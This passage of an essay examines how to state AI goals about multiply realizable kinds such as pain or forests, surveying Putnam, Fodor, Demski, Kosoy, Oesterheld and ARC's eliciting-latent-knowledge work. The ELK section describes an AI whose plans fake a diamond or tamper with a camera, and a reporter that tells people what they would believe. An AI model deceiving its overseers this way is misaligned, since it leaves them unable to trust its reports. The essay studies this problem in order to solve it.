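Lawrence Shapiro denies that multiple realization is widespread in nature, and *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* discusses his attempt to protect the special sciences from that denial. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set a stricter test, under which two things realize a kind differently only if they do the same job in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design fail the test because the metal makes no difference to how they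 pull a cork. They argue that few of the cases philosophers cite as multiple realization of the mind pass it.

If they are right, a physical condition written for human pain might cover other mammals without much change. This helps less with an agent that can build things, because a kind with one realizer in nature could gain others through engineering. Fodor made nearly this point in 1974, when he wrote that the classical picture of reduction was at the mercy of progress in computer simulation.

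### Why temperature doesn't need a list

Temperature was Putnam's model of a successful identity, yet it has several realizers too. For a gas of single atoms, a simple solid that isn't too cold, and the radiation in an otherwise empty box, the energy $E$ depends on temperature like this:

$$E_{\text{gas}} = \tfrac{3}{2}Nk_BT, \qquad E_{\text{solid}} = 3Nk_BT, \qquad E_{\text{rad}} = aVT^4$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms, $V$ the volume and $a$ a constant, about $7.6 \times 10^{-16}$ in SI units. At 293 kelvins, a litre of such a gas at atmospheric pressure holds about 150 joules of this energy, while a litre of radiation holds less than six billionths of a joule. Anyone who saw only the three formulas might call temperature wildly disjunctive.

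But all three follow from one condition, which says how much a system's entropy $S$ rises when it gains a little energy at fixed volume:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial E}$$

For the gas, $S = \tfrac{3}{2}Nk_B\ln E$ plus terms that don't involve $E$. Differentiating gives $1/T = 3Nk_B/2E$, which rearranges to the first formula. For radiation, $S = \tfrac{4}{3}(aV)^{1/4}E^{3/4}$, so $1/T = (aV/E)^{1/4}$, which rearranges to the third.

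The condition also applies to systems that nobody had listed. In 1951 the physicists Edward Purcell and Robert Pound prepared the nuclear spins in a crystal of lithium fluoride so that adding energy lowered their entropy. The condition assigns those spins a negative temperature, which no one could have found by looking up the formulas for gases, solids and radiation.

The statistical definition of temperature also puts its different realizers on one scale. If a gas and a box of radiation can exchange energy, their total entropy is highest when $\partial S/\partial E$ is the same for both. At that point the net flow of energy between them stops, which is what it means for them to be equally hot. For ordinary matter, physicists know how to choose the coarse-graining that entropy requires.

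Temperature has many realizers, but a principle generates them, and we can use it to work out whether a new system belongs. Fodor and Kim describe money and pain as kinds whose realizers can only be listed, with no such principle to settle new cases.

### Laws and extensions

Most of the argument against reduction is about laws, and a utility function doesn't have to state any. It only needs $f$ to have the right extension. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then finds a physical predicate that applies to exactly the exchanges of money that took place. He says such a predicate must exist if every exchange is a physical event. But he objects that only brute enumeration could convince us that it fits, that it would almost certainly not be a natural kind of physics, and that it would not cover exchanges that could have happened but didn't.

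The complaint about natural kinds doesn't matter for goals. No law of physics mentions places three miles from the Eiffel Tower, but a delivery company can have the goal of getting parcels to them. An agent can score outcomes with an ugly disjunction as easily as with an elegant one, provided the disjunction is short enough to store and run.

The other two complaints do matter. An agent chooses by comparing possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. The econophysicist's predicate fits only the actual history, and it becomes available only after every choice has been made. An agent that cares about money needs a condition that correctly identifies money in every outcome it might bring about, which is close to the lawful connection that Fodor thought was missing.

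Kim similarly argues that someone designing a system with a given psychology needs physical conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for each mental state, because the designer has to control both when the state occurs and when it doesn't. A goal of reducing pain needs such conditions too. If its conditions are sufficient for pain but not necessary, the agent will ignore any pain that occurs without them.

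The jade example also illustrates a problem about evidence. Suppose programmers train a pain detector on brain scans from a million people and it is almost always right. This is like testing a jade detector on a million samples of jadeite and no nephrite. The pain detector's accuracy on human brains is little evidence of its accuracy on other kinds of brain, and the programmers couldn't discover this limit from the accuracy figure alone.

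### A human, an octopus and a robot

Suppose the programmers want an agent to reduce pain, and they write the goal as a list with one entry for each kind of sufferer:

$$U(s) = -\left[w_hN_h(s) + w_oN_o(s) + w_aN_a(s)\right]$$

The three $N$ terms measure the physical realizers of pain in humans, octopuses and an artificial system, and each $w$ is a weight. The human term is the easiest to specify, because people can say when something hurts and researchers can look for a physical condition in the brain that matches those reports.

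If the physical definition of pain covers only how pain is realized in humans, the agent assigns no pain to an octopus being boiled, even though the programmers never decided that octopuses can't suffer.

To fill in $N_o$, a biologist has to pick out the relevant states of an octopus's nervous system, much of which is in its arms. Since the octopus can't report pain, the biologist would probably look for states that injury causes, that the animal works to avoid, and that change what it does later. These are roughly the marks of pain on Putnam's account. The human entry alone isn't enough to identify these states, so the biologist needs a view about what makes both the human and octopus states pain before adding the octopus entry to the list.

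A robot could have damage sensors in its casing, rank their signals near the bottom of its preferences, and learn to avoid whatever sets them off. On Putnam's rough account it can feel pain, so $N_a$ should count those states. Someone who thinks pain requires living nerve cells would include the octopus and leave out the robot. Someone who thinks pain is simply whatever hurts would want to know whether the robot's states hurt, which neither of the other views settles for them. All three could agree on every entry for humans and octopuses. Adding more animals would do little to decide between these views, because in animals the functional role and the nerve cells nearly always occur together.

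The programmers could hedge by giving Putnam's view and the nerve-cell view equal odds, so that $f$ assigns probability one half to the robot being in pain. This is sensible, but the probability comes from their opinion of the two principles, and nothing in the list supports it.

The goal would also need weights for comparing pains in different creatures. With temperature, the principle that covers gases and radiation also determines when they are equally hot, which is when no net heat flows between them in contact. There is no such test for a human pain and an octopus pain. Putnam's account ranks a pain within one creature's preferences, which gives no common unit for two creatures. If Kim is right that "pain" may pick out no single property, there might be no correct weights, and the programmers would just have to choose them.

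A functional principle like Putnam's would extend the list to new cases. It would still count as a physical condition if a system's microstate determines which table of states the system follows, but Putnam later argued that the microstate does not determine this.

### Pärnpuu's sorting

In a master's thesis, Pärnpuu applies this literature to ontology identification, classifying changes in how finely an agent models the world by how the old categories relate to the new ones. In the easiest cases, the agent can translate its goal using bridge laws, such as those linking heat to molecular motion. Multiple realizability makes translation harder because no simple bridge law is sure to pick out the right concept. The hardest cases involve incommensurable theories, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's term for theories whose concepts have no logical relation to each other. Pärnpuu puts the move from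 Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity in this group and says that an agent could not make it through further observation alone, but would have to understand the theories.

The ranking doesn't work very well, because temperature is multiply realized and physicists can still translate it exactly into physical terms. Pärnpuu says bridge laws stop working once a kind has many realizers, but Kim's local bridge laws still work for every listed structure and fail only for unlisted ones. The thesis also uses Fodor's standard for reduction, which requires lawful links between kinds, although weaker links could be enough to translate a goal.

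Pärnpuu also classifies some cases oddly. In one, a health-care agent defines humans as biological organisms with certain DNA and body parts, and then meets people with brain chips and artificial limbs. Pärnpuu classifies this as a change of social context, since people may revise what they mean by "human", but it is just as much a case of a kind acquiring a new realizer. Pärnpuu does say that the classes have no sharp boundaries and that most real cases involve more than one.

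Pärnpuu's thesis compares eye colour with pain. Different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes, so an agent that knew of only one combination would have an incomplete definition without realising it. But it could look at people's eyes, find blue ones that its definition missed, and correct the definition. Pärnpuu notes that watching behaviour is a much less reliable check for mental states. An agent with an incomplete definition of pain could therefore observe a new kind of sufferer closely and find no reason to extend the definition.

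## The case for stating goals in higher-level terms

People can want less pain without having a physical definition of pain, even an incomplete one. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that a rational agent doesn't need such definitions either. He rejects reductive utility, the view that utility is a computable function of "worlds", meaning complete physical configurations of the universe.

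A goal written at the level of physics takes only physical facts as input, so it needs its own detectors for beauty or consciousness. Moral facts can affect the agent's preferences only if they follow from facts about the world.

The one real attraction of reductive utility is that it lets an agent care about things it will never observe. An agent that cared only about its own observations would have no reason to prefer a healthy forest to a convincing film of one. Any replacement should keep this advantage.

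### Valuing events instead of worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory assigns both probability and desirability to events, such as the survival of a forest. The mathematician Ethan Bolker put the theory into axioms in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the motivation using an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had treated a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome with a value of its own. But the value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning, with no obvious place to stop.

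Jeffrey's theory doesn't need a stopping place. It requires only that the values of different events fit together. If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability for an event and $V$ is the event's desirability.

Suppose an agent thinks a forest has a 0.2 probability of surviving with its songbirds, which it values at 10, and a 0.3 probability of surviving without them, which it values at 5. The value of the forest surviving is then

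$$\frac{0.2 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 5}{0.2 + 0.3} = 7$$

This calculation doesn't refer to particles. The result depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its tastes. If a bird disease spreads and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.4, the value of the forest surviving falls to 6, even though the agent likes songbirds as much as before.

The agent can also break down the value of 10. It might be the probability-weighted average of a forest with nightingales (probability 0.05, value 16) and a forest with only more common songbirds (probability 0.15, value 8). Bolker's axioms require that every event can be divided further in this way, which makes the collection of events atomless. A complete description of a world could not be divided, so the collection doesn't contain one, and the agent never has to evaluate a whole world.

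All of this is compatible with forests consisting of particles. Broome describes events as sets of possible worlds, and the theory excludes only single-world sets. Demski also accepts that a physicalist can use the theory.

The agent still needs some way to detect forests, but this is now part of its beliefs rather than its utility function. To act, it has to turn what its cameras record into a probability that the forest survives. If it comes to describe the world in terms of particles, it needs the probability that a forest is present given some arrangement of particles, which is the probabilistic version of $f$, the map from microstates to higher-level descriptions. This is easier in one respect, because the agent needs these probabilities only for the evidence it meets and the plans it considers, while a utility function over microstates has to return a number for every microstate.

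### A button that the agent may never press

Demski also objects to the claim that utility must be computable. In his example, an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day before the press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program can read the digits until it finds a 1 and then print 10. But if the string is all zeros, the program will read forever.

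No program can solve this. Suppose we want an answer accurate to within 1. Given endless zeros, a correct program would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say a thousand. It would then print the same number for a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, where the right answer is 10. Any program that stops has read only part of the history, so computable utility must be continuous, meaning that two worlds that agree on enough of their digits must have nearly the same utility.

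Some goals about higher-level kinds have this problem too. If an agent wants a species never to die out, it can't confirm from any finite stretch of history that it has succeeded. The programmers could make the goal computable by adding $2^{-t}$ to the utility if the species survives in year $t$, since the first $n$ years would then fix the total to within $2^{-n}$. But that is a different goal, and an agent pursuing it would hardly care whether the species died out in year 100.

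An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press it, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that it ever will is $1/(1+2^n)$, so the value of its situation is

$$\frac{20}{1+2^n} - 10$$

This is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately and never has to calculate the utility of an endless string of zeros.

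### Kosoy's objections

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy shows that this solution depends on the agent having convenient beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that someone chose a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and that the button gets pressed on day $n$ if and only if the program halts after $n$ steps. The agent can calculate the probability of any finite history by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever halts, called Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this number to arbitrary precision, so the value of the agent's situation is uncomputable too.

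Demski hoped to handle such cases with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent using it can hold any expectations that a bettor couldn't easily exploit, so it can estimate Chaitin's constant without computing it. But Demski admitted that the estimates may never become correct. If delay had some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would eventually do so. Kosoy was not persuaded that logical induction solves the problem, and doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

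Her other objection matters more for goals about organisms or pain. She agrees that having to restate a goal whenever an agent's physics improves is a real problem, but she thinks Jeffrey's theory at best hints at a solution. The theory takes events as given, without specifying the language in which an agent describes them or how their desirability changes when the agent observes something new. So it can't determine what "the forest survives" means to an agent that now models the world as quantum fields. Kosoy also thinks an agent can keep its utility function, because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses one to tackle the same problem.

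Demski later conceded that he had conflated three points and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". The points were that beliefs can be about events without there being worlds, that utility can be assigned to events too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange to someone who accepts this. An agent can value events without having an uncomputable goal, so Kosoy's random program doesn't count against stating goals in terms of forests and pain, though her objection about language does.

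### What "ghost" refers to

When programmers give an AI a goal about forests or pain, the terms usually come from a person's model of the world. That model contains trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person infers from light and sound. These inferred quantities are called latent variables, and Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are functions of them. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily somewhere. They want this to be true, not just to believe it, even though they may never find out whether it is.

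An AI that tries to help such a person can easily serve the belief instead. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives low rankings to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but not to a world where a genocide is taking place and the pictures don't show it. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but the person would then have to predict their effects. Some actions might not fit into the person's model of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern person's.

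The AI should therefore aim at the thing itself, which may not exist. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, and would not settle for a false belief that they are. An AI that adopted this person's model of the world would make bad predictions, but a better model would contain nothing that matched "ghost". Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or which variables in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do.

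If programmers state a goal in a person's own terms, they don't have to define "organism", because the person's model already includes organisms and she can reason about them without a definition. But the programmers then have to work out what her word refers to in the AI's model, and the errors can differ from those a definition produces. A definition based on DNA wrongly counts a vat of DNA as alive. A word may instead refer to nothing, like "ghost", or it may fit two things when nothing in her model determines which one she means, as when "jade" turned out to cover two minerals.

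Kosoy, reviewing *The Pointers Problem*, suggests treating the person as someone who is still learning. In her model, the person starts with a loose picture of the world that leaves many details open. They also have many hypotheses about the details, and each hypothesis includes a map $\iota$ from its own states to states of the loose picture. If $r$ is the reward for a state of the loose picture, then the reward for a detailed state $s$ is

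$$r(\iota(s))$$

This has the same form as $u(f(s))$, with a separate $f$ for each hypothesis. If the loose picture allows the number of ghosts to be zero, the person's goal can survive the discovery that there are none. But the maps from each hypothesis are simply given in the model, and in practice someone has to supply them.

Wentworth is more hopeful about the concept of a tree than the concept of a ghost, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. In later work, he and Lorell try to specify when two models must share a concept.

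### Learning the link from examples

If nobody can write down the map from an AI's model to a person's words, perhaps a machine could learn it from labelled examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined this idea with an imaginary AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

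To catch such plans, the programmers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter can use the predictor's internal calculations, which should reflect the tampering if they predict its effects correctly. People label the cases simple enough to be sure of the answer, and the programmers hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases.

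Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" maps the predictor's model onto human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so they do equally well on the labelled cases. They differ when a plan fools people, which is when people need the reporter.

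The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so training that favours simple reporters might produce the translator instead. But the translator grows more complicated as the predictor's model gets further from human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to report how many people are in a room when the predictor models the world in terms of low-level physics. Each added layer between people and the physics (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) gives the translator more to translate, while the simulator stays the same size, so eventually the simulator is simpler. A preference for simple reporters may therefore fail when the goal is about people and the agent models the world as fields.

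Favouring fast reporters looked more promising, because the translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done, but Christiano and colleagues found no guarantee that this would select the translator.

In 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year. By October 2024, it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report. Its follow-up idea was to identify a thing in a model by finding the reason for correlations in the model's output. ARC illustrated this with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in a simple simulated world called the Game of Life. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a narrower goal, adopted in 2025, of understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

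The original question has received less attention since then. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the agenda, and says work on telling whether an outcome looks good for the right reasons is "mostly on the back burner". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

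### What reporters learn in practice

Researchers still use the distinction between the translator and the simulator, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Experiments on language models show how easily training on labels can produce the wrong rule. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise true statements from a network's internal activity. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got the answers backwards and classified true statements as false. They had learned a rule that matches truth only when a sentence doesn't contain "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well.

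Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use only easy labels or no labels. When the methods were used to judge whether statements from a political fact-checking website were correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer, as about solutions to maths problems.

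More encouragingly, a probe trained only on statements comparing sizes could distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models were small and old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. Labels for easy cases can evidently train a probe that works on very different cases, but Canavan and colleagues found no method that worked reliably across their tests.

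A method that uses no labels can't learn a concept peculiar to one person. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method without labels did no better than guessing, because the model had no information about this preference.

### How far labels can reach

Any finite set of labelled examples fits many rules. Machine learning works anyway because training favours some of these rules over others, but programmers who give an agent a goal may want a guarantee that it has learned the right rule. There is an argument that no procedure could provide that guarantee.

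Suppose there were an "automated ontology identifier", a procedure that takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled easy cases and produces a reporter. The reporter never answers yes when the right answer is no, and it answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones. Every new yes must be correct, so the programmers can add it to the labels and repeat the procedure with a new predictor. If they can always find a suitable predictor, they can keep going until the reporter answers every case correctly.

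The people who wrote the labels will never have imagined some of those cases. Suppose the question is whether a dog is healthy, and a surgical robot could turn the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its reversed enzymes couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To treat the dog and the diamond differently, the reporter needs information about what people value in each. The labels contain only plain answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds, so they don't seem to provide this information. According to this argument, the procedure is therefore impossible.

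This argument is not a proof, because nobody has shown that the repeated process would reach every case. It also makes the strong assumption that the programmers could always find a suitable predictor, and it assumes that the question has a right answer in every case. If the mirror-image dog counts as unhealthy, then anyone who assumes a procedure guaranteed to answer correctly has already assumed that the procedure can find this out.

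If some cases have no right answer, the reporter could decline to answer them. An agent that wanted to keep a dog healthy could then choose ordinary surgery, which raises no such doubts. But the reporter would have to recognise that turning the dog into its mirror image is a doubtful case and that carrying it across the room isn't. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might label the dog healthy in both cases.

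## The case for goals defined over computations

The mirror-image dog would have different molecules from the original, but its brain would work the same way until it starved. Each nerve cell would fire when its counterpart would have fired, so the dog would recognize its owner and get hungry at the usual time. Someone who cared only about the dog's mind might treat the two dogs as the same.

A goal can name what a system computes, whatever the system is made of. One entry for pain could then cover a human, an octopus and a robot, as long as all three performed the relevant computation. Multiple realizability would stop being an obstacle, because whoever wrote the goal would want it to apply to every realizer, including ones nobody had thought of.

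### Defining pain by its role

The philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis worked out how to define a word by the role of the thing it names. We start with a theory that uses the word, such as this very small one: damage to the body causes pain, pain causes anxiety and makes the creature pull away, and anxiety makes it startle easily. Then we replace the mental words with variables:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\;[\text{damage causes } x;\; x \text{ causes } y \text{ and withdrawal};\; y \text{ causes startling}]$$

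This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. A creature is in pain if it has states $x$ and $y$ that stand in these relations and it is currently in state $x$. The definition doesn't mention nerve cells, and although it links pain and anxiety to each other, it isn't circular, because neither word appears in it.

Lewis took "pain" to name whichever state fills the role in a given species, while Putnam took it to name the more abstract state of having some state that fills it. Either way, $f$ can search a microstate for anything that fills the role without a prior list of realizers.

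Computational functionalists describe the role as a computation, so a creature is in pain if its brain runs a certain kind of program. A physical system implements a computation when it runs that computation. For a goal about programs, $f$ must therefore determine from a microstate whether a physical system implements a given program.

### Finding preferences in a grid of cells

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tried to formalize a complete moral goal without specifying what its beneficiaries are made of. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total preference satisfaction. Economists who formalize it start with a list of agents and a utility function for each. A description of a physical world includes neither, so Oesterheld's formula has to identify both.

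His physical world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. It consists of a set of cells $C$, a finite set $S$ of possible cell states, and a function $d$ that turns each state of the whole grid into the next. A history $h$ gives the state of the grid at every time step. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states, so it could be a dog, half a dog or a patch of empty space.

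To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld suggests treating it like a very odd organism. We could put it in different surroundings and see what it tends to increase. Entropy would be a poor candidate, since it increases almost everywhere with or without the structure. A goal that someone had tailored to fit the structure's behaviour should also count for less. Bayes' theorem takes care of both points:

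$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

Here $u$ is a utility function over histories, and $str@i$ means that the structure exists at time step $i$. A grid of cells contains no intentions beyond the structure itself, so Oesterheld treats "$u$ is the structure's goal" as equivalent to "someone who wanted to maximise $u$ chose this structure". $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise $u$ would pick the structure. For $P(u)$, he suggests Ray Solomonoff's prior, which gives lower probability to utility functions that take longer programs to describe.

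Suppose 1,000 different structures could fill some patch of the grid, and that only two utility functions are possible for the one that does. One is constant, which amounts to not caring, and it gives each structure a probability of 1/1,000. The other, $u_1$, rewards keeping a nearby region full of live cells. The structure is good at this, so a chooser with $u_1$ would pick it with probability 1/10. If $u_1$ has a prior of 0.01, then

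$$P(u_1 \mid str@i) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 0.50$$

If 100 structures worked equally well, the chooser could pick each with a probability of at most 1/100, and the result would fall to about 0.09.

A structure's welfare is the average of all the utility functions it might have, weighted by these probabilities. The goal adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

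$$\sum_i \sum_{str@i} \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h)$$

If the history scores 10 on $u_1$ and 0 on the constant function, the structure in the example contributes about 5. The sum also includes structures that no one would call agents. Even the 100-cell world has $2^{100}$ structures at each time step. Oesterheld relies on the meaningless structures having nearly all their probability on constant functions, which do not affect any choice.

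This is a goal at the level of physics, since its only input is a history of cells. It also doesn't rely on a list of creatures that could become outdated. But its results depend heavily on the priors. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of programming language, and each extra bit of program length halves the probability. If another language needed ten more bits to describe $u_1$, the probability that the structure has the utility function $u_1$ would fall from about 50% to about 0.1%. Oesterheld accepts that the priors are subjective and doesn't specify them. He also doesn't specify $P(str@i \mid u)$, which requires a theory of rational choice that decision theorists haven't agreed on.

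The goal also has no common unit for measuring different creatures' preferences. The functions $u$ and $2u$ express the same preferences, but $2u$ counts for twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld sets this problem aside.

No computer could evaluate the formula, because Solomonoff's prior is incomputable. The total may also be infinite or depend on the order in which we add the terms. So it is hard to check whether the goal matches what a preference utilitarian wants. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This worry is hard to dismiss because so many overlapping structures each get a term in the sum, such as a dog and the same dog without one of its hairs.

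### From satisfied preferences to happiness

People can have their preferences satisfied without knowing it. In 2018, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapted the formula to a view on which an agent is happy to the extent that it *believes* its preferences are satisfied. For an agent $a$ at time step $i$, he replaced the true value of the history with the value we would expect if we knew only the agent's physical state:

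$$H_{a@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid a@i)\;\mathbb{E}[u(h) \mid a]$$

His example is Anna, whose main aim is to preserve the environment. She has read books about it, studied statistics and visited the Arctic, and her brain stores traces of all this. If those traces suggest that the environment is in poor condition, she is unhappy according to the formula. If a forest has burned down but no trace of the fire has reached her, the fire lowers her welfare on the 2015 formula but not her happiness on this one.

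The formula treats everything a perfect reasoner could infer from Anna's body as something she knows. Pollutants in her blood might show that a river is dirty, and the formula would count her as less happy about it even if she had never had a blood test. People also draw bad conclusions from what they do know. Oesterheld imagines Bob, whose information implies a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year. Like most drivers, Bob thinks he is better than average, and he puts the chance at 0.0001%, so the formula underestimates his happiness.

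Oesterheld proposes to ignore the irrelevant physical details and look only at the algorithm that the organism implements. Anna's blood would then matter only if her algorithm used it. But he adds that it is difficult to interpret a physical system as performing a computation.

### Which programs does the universe run?

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to define exactly when a universe runs a program. An agent in this theory cares only about which programs the universe runs and what they output.

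The theory starts with a finite set of programs. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program, correctly or not, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all these assignments. If there are two programs that each print 0 or 1, then $\Gamma$ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A hypothesis $\Theta$ has its own set of physical states, $\Phi$, and relates them to members of $\Gamma$. For example, under one hypothesis, a lamp is lit if the first program prints 1 and dark if it prints 0, and nothing physical depends on the second program.

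The bridge transform determines what the physical facts imply about the programs. It adds a set $\alpha$ of the computational universes consistent with those facts. In the simplest case, if the lamp is lit, $\alpha$ is $\{10, 11\}$. The first program prints 1 in both members, so the universe is running that program. The second program's output differs between them, so nothing shows that the universe is running it.

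More formally, the transform considers beliefs $\theta$ about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a physical state. It accepts $\theta$ on two conditions:

- In every triple with positive probability, $y$ is a member of $\alpha$.
- Take any function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$. Replace each $y$ with $s(y)$, and drop the triples where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. What remains must be a belief about $y$ and $x$ that $\Theta$ allows.

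The replacement tests whether a different output would change the physical state. If $\alpha$ contains both 10 and 11, the hypothesis must allow the same physical state with either output.

The link can also be noisy. Suppose the lamp would be lit with probability 0.9 if a program printed 1, and with probability 0.2 if it printed 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions is

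$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.9 - 0.2| + |0.1 - 0.8|\right) = 0.7$$

The transform then allows a probability of at most $1 - d = 0.3$ that the program isn't running.

An agent that was certain of every program's output could not consider how the world would look if an output were different, and the transform would then imply that more or less every program is always running. This is one reason the theory is "infra-Bayesian". An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent has, and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The set can leave a program's output completely open.

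The loss function $L(y, \alpha)$ doesn't take physical states as input, so the agent never has to restate its goal when its physics changes. One hypothesis can describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. The agent applies the bridge transform to each separately and discards the physical states before combining the results.

The agent could instead keep a map like de Blanc's from each physical theory to the goal's own vocabulary. But a hypothesis with a short description of paperclips built in can include strange laws about paperclips with little added complexity. One such law might be that the strength of electromagnetism will change if all the paperclips turn red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would then take these laws more seriously than it should.

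To give such an agent a goal about diamonds, the programmers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. The relevant programs are simulations of that theory. A history with diamonds in it counts as real if the universe runs the programs that simulate it, whether or not the true physics contains atoms. Doing this for a theory that involves chance is still an open problem.

On this definition, a computer that simulated a diamond accurately enough would seem to count as a diamond. An agent could fill the world with such computers and leave no physical diamonds. The same feature would be welcome in a goal about minds, if a mind stays the same whether it runs on neurons or silicon. So goals about computations suit some higher-level kinds much better than others. A simulated forest might satisfy someone who wants to preserve a pattern of growth, but it would not supply timber.

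The theory also differs from Oesterheld's in how it counts duplicates. His sum has a separate term for every structure, so two identical dogs in identical pain count twice. The set $\alpha$ records which outputs the universe reveals but not how many times, so if the two dogs run exactly the same program on the same inputs, their pain counts once.

### An agent that could not want less pain

The original 2021 version of the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the small-scale features of the world might always reveal something that depends on the program. The agent therefore can't be given a goal of reducing pain.

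Suppose the loss is 1 if the universe runs a certain pain program and 0 if it doesn't. The agent plans for the worst case and can't rule out that the program is running somewhere, so it expects a loss of 1 whatever it does and has no reason to prevent the pain.

In general, the agent behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse. This is the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about its own experiences and can have just two, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write $R$ and $G$ for the universe running the agent's program on each experience. The losses must satisfy

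$$L(\varnothing) \ge L(R) \ge L(RG), \qquad L(\varnothing) \ge L(G) \ge L(RG)$$

Having neither experience is the worst outcome and having both is the best. If the green room were a torture chamber, the same inequalities would hold, so the agent would have to rank being tortured at least as high as not existing. More generally, no world could be worse than an empty one, and creating another world could never be bad. Most people can imagine worlds they think would be worse than nothing.

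Kosoy was unsure, but she thought it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists. She also considered that the theory might contain a mistake, or that people should accept the strange conclusion.

In 2025 a second version, the "conservative" bridge transform, removed the principle. Roughly, it keeps only the beliefs in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, so it assumes that the universe runs no more programs than the hypothesis requires. The agent can now believe that a pain program isn't running, and it can prefer that the program not run.

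Under the new version, an agent that knows very little can reach a confident conclusion. An example is a single program that prints 1 or 2 in a world with only one physical state. If the hypothesis leaves the output completely open, the conservative transform yields a confident verdict that the program isn't running. Fixing the output at 1 reverses that verdict, whereas in the original version a more specific hypothesis could only narrow down the possibilities. An agent that had no idea how pain programs relate to physics might therefore be sure that nothing was in pain, which is a dangerous default for an agent meant to reduce pain.

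The theory also lacks proofs that such an agent could learn about its world well enough to act on its goal.

### Putnam's rock

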